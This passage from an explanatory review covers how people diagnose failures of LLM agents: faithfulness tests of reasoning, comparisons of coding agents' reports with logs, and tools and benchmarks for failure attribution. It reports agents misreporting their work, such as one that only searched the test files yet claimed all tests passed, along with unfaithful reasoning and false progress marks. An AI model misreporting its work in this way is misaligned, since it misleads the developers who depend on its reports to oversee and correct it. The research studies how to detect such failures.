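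Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably did not rely on that part of the reasoning. Another method is to ask a question and then its reverse. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and both may be justifications for an answer the model gave for some other reason.

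*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely. According to *Lie to Me*, earlier research also showed that a model can appear faithful while omitting factors that influenced its answer.

An agent's account of its actions can be unreliable as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatically recorded logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents for real work. A typical session had 59 actions, but a typical report made only four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in 11. That may be an overestimate, because a language model did some of the matching between reports and logs, and a manual check found its matching too lenient.

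A summary has to leave things out, so the omissions are not necessarily faults. More seriously, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done. One agent had searched the test files without running them, but it reported that all tests had passed, so a developer who read the report would have had no reason to open the log.

A user can protect herself by separating what the software recorded (clicks, page addresses and screenshots) from what the model wrote (reasons and summaries), and trusting the records when the two conflict. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could help by marking any claimed result that no action in the log had verified. In the pizza order, the claim about three items would then have carried a warning unless the agent had opened the cart to check.

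## Layered summaries of systems with several agents

Some developers split a task among several language-model agents, so that one searches the web while another reads files or writes code. When the result is wrong, the fault may lie in one agent's work, in the instructions it received or in the plan all the agents followed. The log lists their messages, often hundreds of them, in chronological order.

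*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts such a log into layers. It works with systems in which one agent, the *orchestrator*, plans the work, instructs the other agents and judges whether they are making progress. The researchers tested it on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system whose orchestrator directs separate agents for browsing the web, reading files, writing code and running that code.

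### From a stalled plan to a log entry

The layers come from activity theory, a framework for describing human work. In the researchers' example, organising a volunteer event is an *activity*, arranging the volunteers' tasks is an *action* within it, and sending an email is an *operation*. DiLLS applies the same division to a run:

| Layer | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan, why the orchestrator replaced it, and whether each action in it was completed, failed or never started |
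| Action | The operations that agents carried out for one action, with a short summary of each result |
| Operation | The original log entry |

An ordinary log lacks much of the information in the upper layers, so DiLLS prompts the agents to assess themselves as they work, for example by reporting whether an action is complete, whether they are making progress and why a plan needs to change. A language model also summarises the operations afterwards. The upper layers therefore consist largely of text that models wrote about the run, and only the bottom layer records the run directly.

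One of the failed tasks in the study was to find a 2001 article by Sallander and work out how many more questions about dogs than about owners its first table contained. A participant called P6 found a suspected fault by drilling down:

1. In the activity layer, a warning icon marks the point where the orchestrator gave up on one plan and wrote another. P6 compared the two plans and saw that they had led to the same result. Both times, the agents found the article's web address but could not get the information from it.
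2. The agents had nevertheless counted the second attempt as progress, which puzzled her. Clicking on a progress marker opens the list of operations behind it.
3. Selecting an operation opens its log entry. P6 checked the details and concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering everything they had learned under earlier plans.

P6 suggested keeping one record of progress across all the plans. An orchestrator with such a record might have detected that it was repeating itself and looked for the table elsewhere. But Sheng and colleagues did not ask participants to test their repairs, so we don't know whether this one would have worked.

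P6's search began with a false progress marker. She could tell it was false because the two plans' results were visible next to it. If the agents had wrongly marked an action as completed but its result had looked normal, she would have had less reason to open that action.

### What twelve developers reported

The study's 12 participants had all built systems with several agents, so they were not end users. Each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose a different one with a plain chronological log. The study used four failed runs, and three participants examined each run with each tool.

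| Average per participant | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with DiLLS. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because participants had a tutorial and 15 minutes to try the tool beforehand.

The researchers sorted the reports into four types: bad plans, skipped actions, wrong or unclear instructions to an agent, and operations that an agent failed to complete. DiLLS helped most with bad plans and skipped actions. A plain log has no entry for a skipped action, so to notice one, a user has to remember the plan and check it against everything the agents did. In DiLLS, the skipped action still has its own row, with a label such as "not started". One experienced developer said he had never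 realised that agents could move on to the next action before carrying out the previous one.

A user can judge a revised plan only by comparing it with the old one, which may be hundreds of lines earlier in a plain log. One participant said the constant scrolling made his comparisons "challenging and often inaccurate". A failed operation is easier to find because the evidence is often in a single entry, such as an error message.

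### More reports without an answer key

Sheng and colleagues had no list of known faults, so they could not calculate recall or precision. They asked participants to support each report with evidence from the run, but did not establish which reports were correct. Multiplying the averages by the 12 participants gives about 44 reports with DiLLS and 27 with the log. If, for example, half of the 44 and four-fifths of the 27 were correct, participants would have made about 22 correct reports with each tool.

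The researchers also measured how often people agreed. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures reported in a run were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with the log. These percentages match 7 out of 12 and 2 out of 10, but no whole number out of the 44 individual reports with DiLLS or the 27 with the log, so the researchers probably counted each type of failure once per run. If so, two people who reported a bad plan would count as agreeing even if they meant different plans.

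People who report more will also agree more often by chance. On this reading of the figures, each person named an average of 2.4 of the four types with DiLLS and 1.4 with the log. If they had picked types at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 24% of the types anyone named when using DiLLS and 6% when using the log. Agreement was well above chance with both tools, but part of the difference between the tools comes from the number of reports.

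Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Nine of the 12 participants used the status labels to decide which actions to examine. Suppose the orchestrator marks "read the article" as completed when an agent has read only the abstract. Three people who trust that label will all skip the action, and may all blame the calculation after it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models' summaries may contain errors, but they did not measure how often. Higher confidence doesn't prove that participants found the right fault either, since people checking a single agent's trace could feel more confident without judging it more accurately.

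### Automatic flags for users with less expertise

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people with different levels of AI expertise who set up and improve groups of agents. Before designing it, the team interviewed 12 practitioners, including two domain experts with limited knowledge of AI. One said that agents often keep going after something has clearly gone wrong, and another waited up to ten minutes for a run to finish just to check a fix.

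The tool, XAgen, has three main features:

- A flowchart shows the agents, their tasks and the software they use. Each box lights up when its part of the run begins, and users can replay earlier runs.
- A feedback panel lets users comment on any agent's output and edit the agents' instructions.
- A language model acts as a judge, deciding whether each output meets the requirements and giving its reasons. A ring around each box shows how often that task has succeeded in past runs.

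The judge receives the task description, the expected output, any user feedback and the agent's answer. It does not receive the agent's input, so it can detect a wrong result but cannot determine whether the agent that produced it was at fault. If a search agent returns irrelevant papers and a writing agent summarises them faithfully, the judge may flag the writing agent. In algorithmic debugging, a person would also check the writing agent's input before blaming that agent.

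The ring can be ambiguous too, because the software averages the judge's scores, which are 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and 0.5 for an unsure verdict. A half-full ring could mean that the task failed in half of its runs or that the judge gave an unsure verdict every time.

In a study of XAgen, eight people from the researchers' organisation, with widely varying experience of AI development, tried to improve two groups of agents that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. One group of agents designed a web page and the other wrote a review of academic literature. Participants used XAgen for one group and raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, ease of use, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most and found the feedback panel least useful, partly because 20 minutes was too short to run the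 agents repeatedly.

Three participants said the judge helped them find the agent responsible for an error. Some copied its reasons directly into the agents' instructions, and one described its feedback as "sometimes even more thorough than my own". This suggests that they trusted the judge, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how accurate its flags were or how people responded to wrong ones. They reported participants' ratings and comments, but not how many faults participants found. They plan to measure how long people take to find errors and how accurate their corrections are.

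### Explaining a coding agent's failures to non-programmers

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, did compare diagnoses by people with and without technical backgrounds. He ran a single coding agent 87 times on short programming problems and collected 32 failures:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Reached the limit on attempts without making progress | 18 |
| Misunderstood the problem | 9 |
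| Wrote code with faulty logic | 2 |
| Did not test the code | 2 |
| Broke the problem down incorrectly | 1 |

Joshi varied the limit on attempts, sometimes allowing only one, so some failures in the largest group may be due to that limit rather than the agent's reasoning.

His system uses a language model to assign each failure to a category, then produces a report. A diagram shows the agent's steps and marks where it failed. The text below the diagram gives the root cause, explains how it led to the failure and describes the smallest change that would have prevented it. The report ends with recommended repairs.

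Ten software developers and ten people from product management, design and data annotation each diagnosed three failures. For one they had only the raw trace, for another they could also ask a general chatbot of their choice to explain it, and for the third they had Joshi's report.

| Group and measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: accuracy in identifying the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
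| Non-technical participants: accuracy in identifying the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers: time to understand the failure | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Non-technical participants: time to understand the failure | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

With the report, non-technical participants diagnosed failures more accurately than developers did with either alternative. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from 24 percentage points with the raw trace to 13 with the report.

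However, the report named the root cause, so this was partly a reading test, like the experiments with messages about robot failures. The automatic classifier chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures, or 81%. Someone who repeated the classifier's category would have scored between the two groups. To learn whether the report helps people reason about a failure, researchers would need to know how often participants rejected a wrong diagnosis.

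The figures also need caution because parts of the paper are inconsistent. Joshi writes in his discussion that planning failures made up 43.8% of the total, but his count includes only one planning failure in 32. He also claims that people proposed correct repairs with 73% higher accuracy than with the raw trace, but this does not match the scores he reports for either group. With ten people in each group and one failure per format, right-or-wrong scoring could give only multiples of 10%, so the accuracy figures must include partial credit. The direction of the results is plausible, but their size needs independent confirmation.

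### How often an automatic flag is right

Researchers test automatic flags separately, in work called *failure attribution*. A program reads the record of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible, and the researchers compare its answer with a label.

Papers differ in how they define the responsible step. *DCFA* (2026) uses the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose an agent opens the wrong article at step 4, but another agent could still notice the mistake until the system submits its answer at step 12. The responsible step is 4 under the first definition and 12 under the second. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that correcting any one of several steps may prevent the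 failure. A flagged step can therefore be a real mistake even if it isn't the one labeled as responsible.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the scores for these two tasks agent accuracy and step accuracy.

A common test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the runs come from two systems, one of which is Magentic-One. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a method that works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and the numbers or phrases that recur between steps. The method gives a language model the selected steps and a short overview of the whole run. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it named the right agent in 70% of the runs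 and the exact step in 46%. The model also received the correct answer to each task, which a user would rarely have.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small program on labelled failures to recognise the wording of a faulty step. They tested it on both natural errors and errors that researchers had inserted.

| Test | Method | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
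|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues | 184 | 22 | 46% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 1,140 | 156 | 24% |
| TraceElephant (natural failures) | Duan and colleagues | 218 | 27 | 27% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | Duan and colleagues | 6,257 | 6 | 91% |

The 91% is a poor guide to real failures, both because the runs were so short and because of how the researchers inserted the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of the runs with inserted errors, all from one agent system. This method of inserting errors made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step in 310 of them, so a program could find the fault by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading it. Language models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.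 Three models without this training scored between 56% and 59% on the original runs, and the two that Xu and Gao also tested on the altered runs lost at most nine points.

A simple guess can also score well if faults tend to occur in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that always choose the first, middle or last step. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent systems it had not seen in training, it found the exact step in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step found it in 49.4%. But on the natural failures in TraceElephant, the best of these rules was right only 9% of the time, so the program's 27% is a real improvement.

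A flag can help a user even if it misses the exact step. On the long runs in LongRCA, the method that Luo and colleagues tested flagged a step within five steps of the labelled fault 36% of the time. A user who read the flagged step and the five on either side would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching the fault after reading 11 of about 156 steps, or 7% of the run. But the flags missed by an average of 35 steps, so the user would often have to look far beyond those 11 steps.

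A shortlist of suspect steps may be safer than a single flagged step. In another test by Duan and colleagues, on natural failures in runs of about nine steps, the program's first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the fault 78% of the time. Three steps picked at random would have included it 35% of the time. A shortlist also gives the user a reason to compare steps instead of accepting the first one she opens.

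A user who accepted the flagged step without checking it would be wrong more than half the time on every test in the table except the one with inserted errors. Before blaming that step, she should check both its inputs and its result.
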